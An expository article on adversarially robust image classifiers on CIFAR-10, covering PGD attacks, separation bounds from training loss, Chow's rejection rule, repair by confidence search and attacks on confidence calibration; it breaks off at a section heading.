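# Using prediction confidence to reject or repair uncertain inputs in adversarially robust classifiers

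## Answering, rejecting or repairing an attacked input

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An attacker can often mislead it with a change too small for a person to notice, and for more than a decade researchers have tried to train classifiers that resist such changes. The resulting classifiers, called adversarially robust, still give wrong answers on many altered pictures, but these tend to have lower confidence scores than the right answers. A defender can reject an answer when its score is low, or look for a slightly different picture with a high score and classify that one instead.

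The idea comes from *Manifold Assumption and Defenses Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Wu, Jang and colleagues, 2017), which assumes that the natural images of each class lie on a separate thin surface, called a manifold. It also assumes that a good classifier is confident on these manifolds and unconfident away from them. Defending against an attack then means moving the image back to the nearest manifold. *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training* (Wu, Jang and colleagues, 2018) replaced the assumption about confidence with an analysis of robust training.

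Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives an image x as a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled between 0 and 1. Researchers train on 50,000 of the images and test on the other 10,000.

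### Confidence

A neural network for this task first computes one number per class, the logit, which can take any value. The softmax function then turns the ten logits Z₁, …, Z₁₀ into ten positive numbers that add up to 1:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Zᵢ) / (exp(Z₁) + … + exp(Z₁₀))

The network returns the class with the largest F(x)ᵢ, and that largest value is its confidence. Suppose the logit is 4 for horse, 2 for deer and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and eight ones, so softmax gives horse 0.78, deer 0.11 and every other class a little over 0.01. The network returns "horse" with confidence 0.78. With ten classes, the confidence cannot be below 0.1.

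People call these numbers probabilities because they add up to 1, but the formula doesn't guarantee that a network is right on 78% of the images it classifies with a confidence of 0.78.

### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The usual measure of the change is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The attacker may change every value, but none by more than a set limit. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit allows a change of up to eight steps in either direction.

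*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition. For an image x with true class y and a limit η, an attack succeeds if it finds an image x′ that the model assigns to a class other than y, with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ η and every value still between 0 and 1. Some papers instead measure the change by its Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm), usually with a limit of 0.5. This is much stricter than an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, under which an attacker who changes every value by the full amount moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.74.

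To search for x′, an attacker who has the network's parameters can follow its gradient. The quantity to push up is the loss L, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class, and so grows as that probability shrinks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats one update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ, y)) )

The gradient ∇L gives, for each of the 3,072 values, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The attacker moves every value by a fixed step α in that direction. The projection Π then brings any value more than η from the original back within that limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and co-workers treat an older attack, the fast gradient sign method, as the single-step case. A typical setting today is ten steps of 2/255. Four steps are enough to move a value from its starting point to the edge of the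 8/255 budget, and the rest allow the search to change direction.

PGD finds a bad point, but not necessarily the worst one. This affects measurements of robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under the worst attack found so far. A better attack can only lower that figure. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, scores its entries with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks, and records a lower score if another attack produces one. Such an attack lowered the score of one entry, a network with a differential-equation layer, from 71.28% to 64.20%.

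### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence trains the network on attacked images. Ordinary training picks the parameters θ that make the average loss small on the training images as they are. Adversarial training picks them to make the average *worst-case* loss small:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ ]

The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is training against it. The trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each one, updates θ on the results, and repeats the process with new attacks because the old ones no longer suit the updated network. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with ten PGD steps takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

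The loss also gives a reason to expect confidence to be informative. If some x′ within the radius gets a wrong class at 0.99, the correct class has at most 0.01 left, so the loss there is at least 4.6. With a wrong class at 0.5, the loss can be as low as 0.7. Training on the worst case therefore penalizes confident errors most, and it may lower the confidence of an error even when it fails to remove it.

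Repairing an attacked input involves three distances. The trained radius δ is the limit used in the training objective. The attack radius η is the largest change the attacker may make when the model is in use, and it need not equal δ. The search radius ξ is how far the defender may move from the image received. The search can therefore end as far as η + ξ from the original image, but training gives no particular reason to trust the confidence beyond δ. If δ and η are both 8/255, an attacker can use the whole trained radius, and any search step may then take the image outside it. Most papers write ε for both the training limit and the attack limit, and several write δ for the change itself. The text below replaces each ε with δ, η or ξ, depending on which distance it denotes.

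### Confidently wrong, or wrong with low confidence

An ordinary network's confidence is not a useful guide to whether its answer is correct when the input may have been attacked. The ordinary network on RobustBench classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly and 0.0% under attack at 8/255, and attackers can make such a network very confident in its wrong answers. Wu and colleagues drew 300 test images at random and searched within 0.030 of each for a wrong answer with confidence of at least 0.9. They found one for 277 images on an ordinary network and for 26 on the adversarially trained network of Madry and co-workers. Wu and colleagues say a model has separation when few data points have a confidently wrong prediction within a given radius.

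Robust networks also have lower confidence in general. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, found adversarially trained models significantly less overconfident than ordinary ones, even on unaltered images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, reported typical confidence on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images of 60–70% for robust networks and often 95% or more for ordinary ones. A uniform drop in confidence doesn't help a defender, who needs a gap between right and wrong answers. The lower confidence also means that a threshold of 0.9 that suits one robust network could reject most of another's correct answers.

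The same work is relevant to the manifold picture. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise, followed the gradient until the confidence in a chosen class passed 0.9, and measured in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. Real images of one class vary in about 10 directions. An ordinary network's high-confidence images vary in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072, and those of the most robust networks still vary in about 250. So the high-confidence regions are nothing like thin surfaces around the natural images, and most of what they contain looks like noise to a person.

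I would not read too much into this for rejection and repair, because both methods need confidence to behave well only within a distance of a few hundredths from a real image, and these searches began much farther away. However, Salvatore and colleagues report that the distance from noise to a high-confidence region is a reliable proxy for the distance from a natural image, so confidence behaviour far from real images is not entirely separate from behaviour near them.

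### One horse, three outcomes

In an example with invented numbers, the base model (the trained classifier to which the defender adds a rejection rule or a repair search) labels a test image of a horse "horse" with confidence 0.93. An attacker with η = 0.010 uses PGD to make an altered copy and submits it. The model gives the copy a confidence of 0.55 for "deer" and 0.40 for "horse".

If the defender simply answers, the answer is "deer", and it is wrong.

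Suppose instead that the defender rejects every input with confidence below 0.8. The copy gets no class, and a person or a slower system can examine it. But the rule also rejects some unaltered inputs, such as an image of another horse, half hidden by a fence, that the classifier labels correctly with confidence 0.70. That rejection counts as an error in clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images classified correctly.

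To repair the copy, the defender uses PGD, as the attacker did, to run ten searches from it, one per class. Each search raises the probability of its class as far as it can without changing any value by more than ξ, here also 0.010. If the search for horse reaches 0.90, the search for deer 0.75, and the others less, the defender returns "horse", which is correct. But repair always returns some class, and it can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Starting from the half-hidden horse, for example, the search for dog might reach the highest probability.

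Both methods are weaker against an attacker who knows about them. The attacker in this example stopped once the class had changed, but an informed one would keep going and try to raise the confidence in deer to 0.95. The copy would then pass the threshold, and the repair search would be unlikely to move away from deer. An attack designed with full knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. Whether it succeeds here depends on whether the classifier is confidently wrong at some point within η of the horse.

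### How much error is left

The best CIFAR-10 classifiers are far more robust than the one Wu and colleagues used. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues, trained on 300 million synthetic images, ranks first on RobustBench. MeanSparse, a modified version of that network, scores higher under AutoAttack (75.28%), but its score falls to 73.10% under a better-fitted attack. Outside the leaderboard, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% under AutoAttack with a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025).

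| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Correct until attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.0% | 94.78% |
| Madry and co-workers, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 43.10% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 19.97% |
| Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% | 20.79% |

The last column is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. For the leaderboard's first entry, the difference is 1,997 of the 10,000 test images. The model classifies these images correctly until an attacker changes them, and they are the ones repair could recover. The model misclassifies another 632 images without any attack, and a rejection rule might catch some of these as well. RobustBench cannot measure how much either method would gain, because its score does not account for rejections, and Croce and colleagues note that its rules exclude models that run an optimisation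 on each input, as repair does.

Making a classifier robust already lowers its accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 98 robust models on this leaderboard with ordinary models. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy was 12 percentage points below that of the best ordinary model and 7.6 points below that of ordinary models with the same or a similar design. A rejection rule that turns away many clean images adds to this loss.

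Removing the remaining error with more training of the same kind seems to require a very large amount of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and estimated that human-level robustness on CIFAR-10 would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their best model. The curves flatten near 90% robust accuracy. In a small study, they also showed people the attacked images that had fooled this model, and estimated that roughly 10% of all attacked images no longer look like their original label to a person. If that is right, such images account for about ten of the model's twenty-six points of robust error, and rejecting them seems better than returning any class a repair search could find.

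## Testing whether confidence separates right from wrong predictions

A confidence threshold or a repair search can help only if the base model rarely makes confident mistakes near real images, so anyone adding either should check this first. The model's average loss in adversarial training gives a theoretical guarantee, and attacking a sample of test images gives an empirical estimate. The first such estimate for the adversarially trained network of Madry and co-workers was too optimistic.

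### The definition of separation

Wu and colleagues describe separation with a confidence level p, a share of images q and a radius δ. A model F has (p, q, δ)-separation if

Pr[ F(x′)ⱼ ≥ p for some class j ≠ y and some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ ] ≤ q

Here x is a randomly drawn image and y is its true class. The bad event in the brackets is that a wrong class gets a probability of at least p somewhere within δ of x. For example, if a model has (0.9, 0.2, 8/255)-separation, at most 20% of images have a point within 8/255 where a wrong class gets a probability of at least 0.9. The bad event can only become rarer as p increases and more common as δ increases.

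The definition restricts confidence only on wrong answers. A network that gave each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 on every image would have perfect separation at p = 0.9, even though its confidence would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A defender therefore also has to check how confident the network is when it is right.

Wu and colleagues also define a stricter version, in which the high-confidence regions for different classes are at least δ apart everywhere in the input space, even among images of pure noise. They know of no way to train a model to satisfy it. The version with q allows some bad images, and adversarial training limits how many.

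### From training loss to separation

Proposition 1 of their paper turns the training loss into a value of q. Let ρ be the average worst-case loss, the quantity that adversarial training minimises, with the average taken over all images that the model might meet. Then

share of images with the bad event ≤ ρ / (−ln(1 − p))

The proof takes one image for which the bad event happens and asks what this costs in loss.

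1. At some x′ within δ, a wrong class has probability at least p. The probabilities add up to 1, so the correct class has at most 1 − p.
2. The loss at x′ is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class, so it is at least −ln(1 − p).
3. The worst-case loss of the image is the maximum over all points within δ. Since x′ is one of these points, the worst-case loss is also at least −ln(1 − p).
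4. Every image with the bad event therefore has a worst-case loss of at least −ln(1 − p), and the share of bad images cannot exceed the share of images with a loss that high.
5. Markov's inequality limits that second share. If a quantity is never negative and has average ρ, then the share of cases in which it reaches a is at most ρ/a, because those cases alone add at least their share times a to the average. Cross-entropy loss is never negative, so setting a = −ln(1 − p) completes the proof.

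With an average worst-case loss of 0.5, the proposition gives these bounds:

| Confidence p of the wrong answer | Smallest loss it can cause | Largest possible share of images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.11 |

Wu and colleagues use logarithms to base 2, which multiplies the loss and the denominator by the same factor and leaves the bound unchanged.

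The bound goes to zero as p approaches 1, but slowly. Halving it from 0.22 to 0.11 means raising p from 0.9 to 0.99, which leaves out every error with confidence between those values. The bound approaches zero only because the logarithmic loss has no upper limit. If training instead used the squared error (1 − c)², where c is the probability on the correct class, a confident mistake would have a loss of at least p², which is never more than 1. The same argument would then give a bound of ρ/p², which falls only to ρ as p approaches 1.

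### Why low-confidence errors remain

Proposition 2 applies the same reasoning to wrong predictions of any confidence. The classifier predicts a wrong class only if that class has at least as much probability as the correct one, so the correct class has at most one half. The loss is therefore at least 0.69, and the share of images on which an attacker can cause an error is at most ρ/0.69. With ρ = 0.5, this bound is 72%.

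No better bound is possible without further assumptions. For example, a model could be certain of the right answer everywhere near 28% of the images, while near each of the other 72% an attacker can bring it to a tie between the right class and a wrong one. If ties go to the wrong class, the attacker succeeds on 72% of the images. The loss at a tie is 0.69, so the average worst-case loss is only 0.72 × 0.69, or about 0.5. Training can therefore reach a fairly low loss and still leave most images open to an unconfident mistake. Wu and colleagues also give a geometric reason to expect many points where the model is unsure. If natural images lie on thin surfaces, the space around those surfaces is large, and a model has to be unsure somewhere in it.

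A low loss also doesn't ensure that correct predictions are confident. Markov's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.5/0.105, or about 475%, on the share of images whose correct class has a probability of 0.9 or less. Because this bound is above 100%, it rules nothing out.

The same arithmetic shows what Proposition 1 can guarantee for a real network. The model of Madry and co-workers has a robust accuracy of 44.04% at 8/255, so an attacker can cause an error on about 56% of test images. Each of these images has a worst-case loss of at least 0.69, so the average over all test images is at least 0.39. Even if the average were exactly 0.39, Proposition 1 could not guarantee that fewer than 17% of images get a wrong answer at 0.9 confidence. For the leaderboard's first entry, which has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, the figure is 8%.

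### The test on 300 images

The 300-image test by Wu and colleagues directly measures how well confidence separates right from wrong predictions. Their search succeeded on 26 images for the robust model and 277 for the ordinary one. The two models had the same architecture, and the search radius of about 0.03 was nearly the full radius used in training. The search was a modified version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to optimise a change to the image. They drew the images in ten random batches of 30, and the gap appeared in every batch, with 0 to 5 successes for the robust model and 25 to 30 for the ordinary one.

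The observed share for the robust model is 26/300, or 8.7%. To get from there to a statement about all images, Wu and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average over a random sample lands far from the true average. For t yes-or-no outcomes, the probability of missing the true share by ε or more is at most 1/(4ε²t). With t = 300 and ε = 0.1 this is 1/12, which is less than 0.1. So with probability at least 0.9 the true share is at most

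26/300 + 0.1 = 56/300 = 14/75 ≈ 0.187

They conclude that the robust model has separation at p = 0.9 with q = 14/75. By the same reasoning, q for the ordinary model is at least 277/300 − 0.1 = 247/300, or about 0.82.

A stronger attack in the same paper contradicts the upper bound of 14/75 (18.7%). In the rejection experiments, that attack finds a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.9 for 29.7% of the images that the robust model classifies correctly. The bound, however, applies to the whole test set, because the appendix treats its 300 images as independent random draws from that set, whether or not the model classifies them correctly. The model classifies about 87% of test images correctly, so the attack's 29.7% is about 26% of the whole test set. That exceeds 18.7% even if none of the misclassified images had a confidently wrong point nearby.

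Sampling error cannot explain the gap either. If 26% of test images have such a point and the search never missed one, it should have succeeded for about 78 of the 300 images, give or take about eight, but it succeeded for only 26.

The search probably missed many of the points. When it succeeds, anyone can confirm the bad event by feeding the returned image to the model and reading off the confidence, but when it fails, such a point may still exist. The count of 26 is therefore a lower bound on the number of bad images among the 300. Chebyshev's inequality covers the error from testing 300 images instead of all of them, but not the error from points the attack misses. So 14/75 is an upper bound only on how often this particular attack succeeds, and the 29.7% is a lower bound that a better attack could raise.

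The asymmetry is not a problem for the ordinary model, because its 82% is a lower bound, which a stronger attack could only raise. The comparison between the models also holds in substance, since 26% is far below 82%.

The stronger result is also consistent with Proposition 1. If 26% of test images have a worst-case loss of at least 2.30 and another 30% have one of at least 0.69, the average is at least 0.8. The proposition's upper limit on the share of images with a confident error is then at least 35%. The theorem is correct, but it assumes a small loss, which this model does not have on test images at this radius.

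Wu and colleagues give two partial explanations for why confidence is a poor guide near 0.03. First, the objective covers all the images that might occur, but training can lower the loss only on a finite set of them, so the loss on new images may stay well above what the theorem requires. Second, they suspect that some classes are not well separated in the images themselves. For example, the model classifies one test image of a cat with only about 50% confidence, and after an attack it classifies the image as a frog with about 75% confidence. They note that a photograph doesn't preserve an animal's real size, so a cat and a frog can fill the same part of the picture. If two natural images of different classes are nearly alike, no training method can keep the confident regions around them far apart.

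A defender who repeats the test can search for each of the nine wrong classes on every test image, from several random starting points, and record the highest probability that any wrong class reached. For every value of p, the share of images whose recorded probability is at least p then estimates q. The defender should compare this share with the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly with a confidence of at least p. A threshold of p is useful only if the first share is low and the second is high.

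### Calibration and ranking in newer robust models

Most studies of confidence in robust networks don't test whether it separates right from wrong predictions. Many measure calibration instead, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is computed by grouping predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each.

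The effect of adversarial training on calibration depends on which models are compared. Grabinski and colleagues (2022) found that it improves calibration in convolutional networks. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) studied 326 classifiers for ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, and found no significant correlation between robustness and calibration. When they compared eleven adversarially trained models with their ordinary counterparts, the robust models had a slightly higher calibration error (0.0068 against 0.0056), though the evidence for a real difference is weak. They did reproduce the 2022 result on a narrower set of models similar to the original one. Robust networks are less overconfident than ordinary ones, but they can still be poorly calibrated if they are too cautious.

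For rejection and repair, calibration matters less than ranking. A model that gives every prediction a confidence of 0.87 and is right 87% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could pick out its mistakes. A badly calibrated model can still work well if its right answers nearly always have higher confidence than its wrong ones.

In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) tested how well uncertainty ranks wrong predictions above right ones for six adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. One measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction looks more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, where 50% is chance. For plain adversarial training, they report an AUROC of 83.6% on unaltered images and 96.1% under AutoAttack.

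Higher robust accuracy did not reliably bring better ranking by confidence. A newer method, IKL-AT, had an average accuracy over clean and attacked images of 69.90%, against 68.05% for plain adversarial training. Yet its rate of accepted mistakes, averaged over all possible thresholds, was also higher, at 8.00% against 7.85%. IKL-AT made fewer mistakes overall, so this rate should have been lower, and the increase means that the ranking got worse. Sournac and colleagues also measured what share of attacked images a defender could accept if at most 5% of the accepted predictions may be wrong. With three of the methods, the defender could accept only between 18% and 26%, although these models classified about half of the attacked images correctly.

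From such results they conclude that uncertainty no longer separates right from wrong predictions under attack. That seems too strong, given that plain adversarial training has an AUROC of 96.1%. However, AutoAttack is designed only to change the label, so this figure measures performance against attackers who ignore the confidence score. A defender who uses a confidence threshold must also expect attackers who try to raise the model's confidence in the wrong label.

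Average confidence can also mislead because it depends partly on the network's design. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that a baseline network gave its wrong predictions an average confidence of 63.77% under a 100-step PGD attack. Adding a module that strengthens or weakens the network's internal signals changed this average to 87.23% or 43.78%, depending on the setting. Even with an average of 43.78%, a fair number of wrong predictions could still have confidence above 90%, and these are the errors that matter when using confidence to separate right from wrong predictions.

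Without adversarial training, a classifier can be more confident on attacked images than on clean ones. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested how well confidence distinguishes the two. Under PGD at only 2/255, confidence had an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than guessing, because attacked images tended to receive higher confidence. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) likewise reports lower uncertainty on attacked inputs for CLIP, a model that matches images to text.

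Kalita and Singh compared confidence with a consistency score, which measures whether a prediction stays the same under mild changes such as blur, a small rotation or JPEG compression. The consistency score reached 0.83 on the attacked images, but on clean images it detected mistakes less well than confidence did, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. An attacker who took the score into account could evade it, but would fool the classifier much less often.

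### Attacks on the confidence score

An attacker can also change the confidence without changing the predicted class. Galil and El-Yaniv introduced such an attack in 2021, and *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) studied the idea systematically. An underconfidence attack shrinks the gap between the probabilities of the predicted class and the runner-up, and an overconfidence attack pushes the probability of the predicted class towards 1. Both discard any step that would change the predicted class.

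The underconfidence attack can cause needless rejections when a defender rejects uncertain inputs. The model still labels the horse "horse", but its confidence drops from 0.93 to just above that of the runner-up, and the image goes to a person for review. An attacker who does this to many images can overload the reviewers. The overconfidence attack can raise the model's confidence above the threshold on images that it misclassifies even without an attack, so that the defender accepts the mistakes. Separation covers this second danger, because the bad event includes confident errors near images that the model already gets wrong, but it doesn't protect against needless rejections.

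Obadinma and colleagues' maximum miscalibration attack combines the two, lowering the confidence of every right answer as far as possible and raising that of every wrong answer to 1. For a model with K classes and accuracy a, the calibration error can then reach 1 − a/K. Each right answer has a confidence of at least 1/K, so it contributes a gap of at most 1 − 1/K, while each wrong answer contributes a gap of 1. Averaging these gaps over the right answers (a share a) and the wrong answers (a share 1 − a) gives the formula. With ten classes and an accuracy of 87%, the limit is 0.913, and the accuracy doesn't change. In their experiments with convolutional networks and vision transformers, attackers who could only query the model still skewed its confidence severely. A range of defences, including adversarial training on these attacks, left significant weaknesses.

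Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues are more optimistic in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024). They measured how far an attacker can move the entropy of predictions from 15 robust CIFAR-10 models and 8 robust ImageNet models, all taken from RobustBench. Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread across classes. They conclude that ordinary adversarial training makes both kinds of attack harder without any special defence.

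Their theory explains why robust models are cautious. Take two classes, and suppose that a share z of the images that look a certain way are horses and the rest are deer. Ordinary training does best by giving horse the probability z. If an attacker can shift either probability by β, the output that minimises the worst-case loss becomes

α = z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the model should assign horse a probability of 0.74 instead of 0.9. Robust training thus moves predictions towards one half, so an attacker must shift them further to reach high confidence.

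This argument supports rejection only in part. A defender who lowers the threshold to suit a cautious model loses some of the advantage. The derivation also treats β as fixed, although training changes how far an attacker can move the output. The overconfidence attack that Ledda and colleagues use raises confidence in the class the model already predicts, which does no harm when that class is right. An attacker is more dangerous when they first change the label and then raise confidence in the new one, as in the test on 300 images. Ledda and colleagues also average their summary measure over images, so it could improve while a minority of images still had confidently wrong points nearby.

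Underconfidence has received less attention than overconfidence. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) search for slightly altered images that reveal underconfidence, and train on these together with ordinary adversarial examples. Confidence is also vulnerable in models that answer questions about images. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes an attack that changes only the confidence and leaves every character of the written answer the same. None of the confidence measures tested stayed both informative and robust.

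All these results come from running attacks, so, as with the test on 300 images, a stronger attack may find more failures. Only a proof can put an upper limit on the effect of every allowed change. *CalCErt* (2026) provides such a proof for the calibration of medical image classifiers. It combines the calibration measured on a sample, an allowance for sampling error, and a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the confidence can change as the image changes. Wu and colleagues' estimate of 14/75 has counterparts to the first two parts but uses an attack instead of the Lipschitz bound.

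## Rejecting inputs below a confidence threshold

To reject unreliable inputs, a defender picks a threshold p and compares it with the base model's largest class probability, F(x)ᵢ. If F(x)ᵢ is at least p, the model returns class i. Otherwise it returns ⊥, meaning "no answer". The defender doesn't have to retrain the network, so the hard part is choosing p.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters when poor printing or noise in the machine has spoiled some of the characters. The design has one channel for each character and another for rejection. One goal was to minimize the expected loss, given a stated loss for each outcome, and the other was to minimize the error rate for a given rejection rate.

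The cost version leads to a simple threshold. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs c. If the predicted class is right with probability P, answering costs 1 − P on average, while rejecting always costs c. Answering is therefore the cheaper choice when P is at least 1 − c, so the defender should set

p = 1 − c

A threshold of 0.9 suits a defender for whom one mistake is as bad as ten rejections, and a threshold of 0.99 suits one for whom it is as bad as a hundred. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) uses the same conversion to score language models, so at a threshold of 0.75 a mistake counts as much as four rejections.

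In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) note that c, the penalty for a rejection, should be higher than the penalty for a right answer but lower than the expected penalty for a random guess. With two classes, a random guess is wrong half the time, so c must be below 0.5. With ten classes, it is wrong 90% of the time, so c can be as high as 0.9 and the threshold as low as 0.1.

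Rejection may help only a little, even when mistakes are penalized much more heavily than rejections. Jiang studied two-class problems with no errors in the labels, where a classifier must learn from examples both what to answer and when to reject. If the penalty for a mistake is K times the penalty for a rejection (for K above 2), rejecting can lower the worst-case expected penalty by a factor of at most K/2. A confidence threshold of 0.9 corresponds to K = 10, so the factor is at most five. For some families of classifiers, including those that separate the classes with a flat boundary in two or more dimensions, the factor stays below a fixed limit however large K is, given enough examples.

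Chow's rule also assumes that P is the true probability of being right, but a network supplies only its confidence. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that the rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class, which worked better on remote-sensing images. However, separate thresholds let an attacker aim for whichever wrong class is easiest to get accepted.

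Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, object that Chow's rule covers only noise in the data, not what a model has failed to learn from too few examples. Their predictor abstains when its expected loss exceeds that of an ideal predictor by more than the rejection cost. This criterion seems closer to the problem of adversarial examples, since a person can still recognise most attacked images. But the predictor would also answer when an image is ambiguous, because an ideal predictor could do no better. A defender who wants to avoid mistakes would usually reject such an image.

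### Setting the threshold from clean images

A defender who cannot quantify the harm of a rejection can instead choose what share of correctly classified clean images to reject. The defender sorts held-out images that the model classifies correctly by confidence, then sets p so that the chosen share falls below it. For the network of Madry and co-workers, rejecting 10% to 13% of these images gives a threshold of about 0.9. This method only requires confidence to rank predictions well, whereas setting p = 1 − c requires it to be a correct probability.

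Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compared three goals: minimizing the total penalty for mistakes and rejections, accepting as many inputs as possible at a given error rate among those accepted, and minimizing that error rate for a given share of accepted inputs. They proved that all three have optimal strategies of the same form, which reject an input when its expected loss is above some threshold. So in theory a defender can fix the error rate or the share of accepted inputs instead of weighing mistakes against rejections, which is useful when the two have different units, such as harm to patients and hours of a doctor's time.

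A rejection threshold can come with a guarantee about the error rate. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) use conformal prediction, which compares a new input with past examples under each possible label. It drops every label that would make the input more unusual than nearly all of those examples, and it drops the true label with a probability ε that the user chooses. In a two-class task, the system answers only if exactly one label is left. Keeping both labels is never an error, so all the errors occur on inputs with one label or none left. If ε is 5%, and one label is left for 80% of inputs and two for the rest, the error rate among the answers is 5/80, or 6.25%.

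The guarantee assumes that new inputs are exchangeable with the past examples, meaning that every ordering of the new and past examples together is equally likely. An attacker breaks this assumption by altering only the new inputs. Any threshold set on clean images has the same limitation. The defender knows how many clean images the threshold will reject, but has to run attacks to learn how many wrong answers it will stop.

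### The experiment on 1,000 images

Wu and colleagues ran such attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images that Madry and co-workers' network classifies correctly. For each image and each of the nine wrong classes, they used PGD to push the probability of that class as high as possible. The attack used 10 random starts and 100 steps, compared with one start and 20 steps in Madry and co-workers' original attack. They kept the adversarial example with the highest confidence for each image. They then counted how many of these examples and how many of the 1,000 clean images passed the threshold.

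| Attack radius η | Threshold p | Wrong answers without rejection | Wrong answers accepted | Clean images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.90 | 11% | 2.2% | 86.7% |
| 0.010 | 0.99 | 11% | 0.0% | 72.6% |
| 0.020 | 0.90 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 90.0% |
| 0.020 | 0.99 | 21.7% | 3.8% | 75.4% |
| 0.030 | 0.90 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 90.0% |
| 0.030 | 0.99 | 34.7% | 16.0% | 76.5% |

The attack radius cannot affect the share of clean images kept, so the last column presumably varies slightly because Wu and colleagues drew a new sample for each radius. As in the test on 300 images, the percentages of wrong answers are only lower bounds.

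A threshold of 0.90 rejects four out of five wrong answers at η = 0.010, but only one in seven at η = 0.030, close to the trained radius. Raising the threshold to 0.99 rejects more wrong answers at every radius, but also another 13 to 15% of clean images. At η = 0.010 this is a poor trade, since it rejects 22 more wrong answers per 1,000 images and 141 more clean ones.

Rejection barely reduces the attack's success rate on an ordinary network. At η = 0.010, the attack succeeds on 99.3% of images without rejection and on 99.1% with a threshold of 0.90, which keeps 97.2% of clean images. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduces the success rate only to 98.9%.

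Hendrickx and colleagues draw a distinction in their survey that helps to explain the contrast. A model may reject an input because two classes are hard to tell apart there, or because the input is unlike anything in the training data. They list adversarial examples among the unfamiliar inputs and note that classifiers trained only to tell classes apart usually cannot recognise unfamiliarity. Adversarial training makes attacked images part of the training data, so the network can learn to be unsure about them, as it would about any other hard image.

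Wu and colleagues give two more reasons why rejection fails near 0.03. First, gradient descent may search only a small part of such a large region during training, so confidence becomes reliable only close to the image. Second, the region includes images that are almost random noise, so it is too large to require correct answers throughout. They suggest requiring correct answers only within about 0.01 and low confidence farther out. Confidence-calibrated training later did something similar.

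The second reason seems overstated. A change of 0.03 per colour value leaves most photographs recognisable, and the best networks on RobustBench now classify most test images correctly at about this radius. So the failure probably has more to do with this network than with the size of the region.

### Robust error with detection

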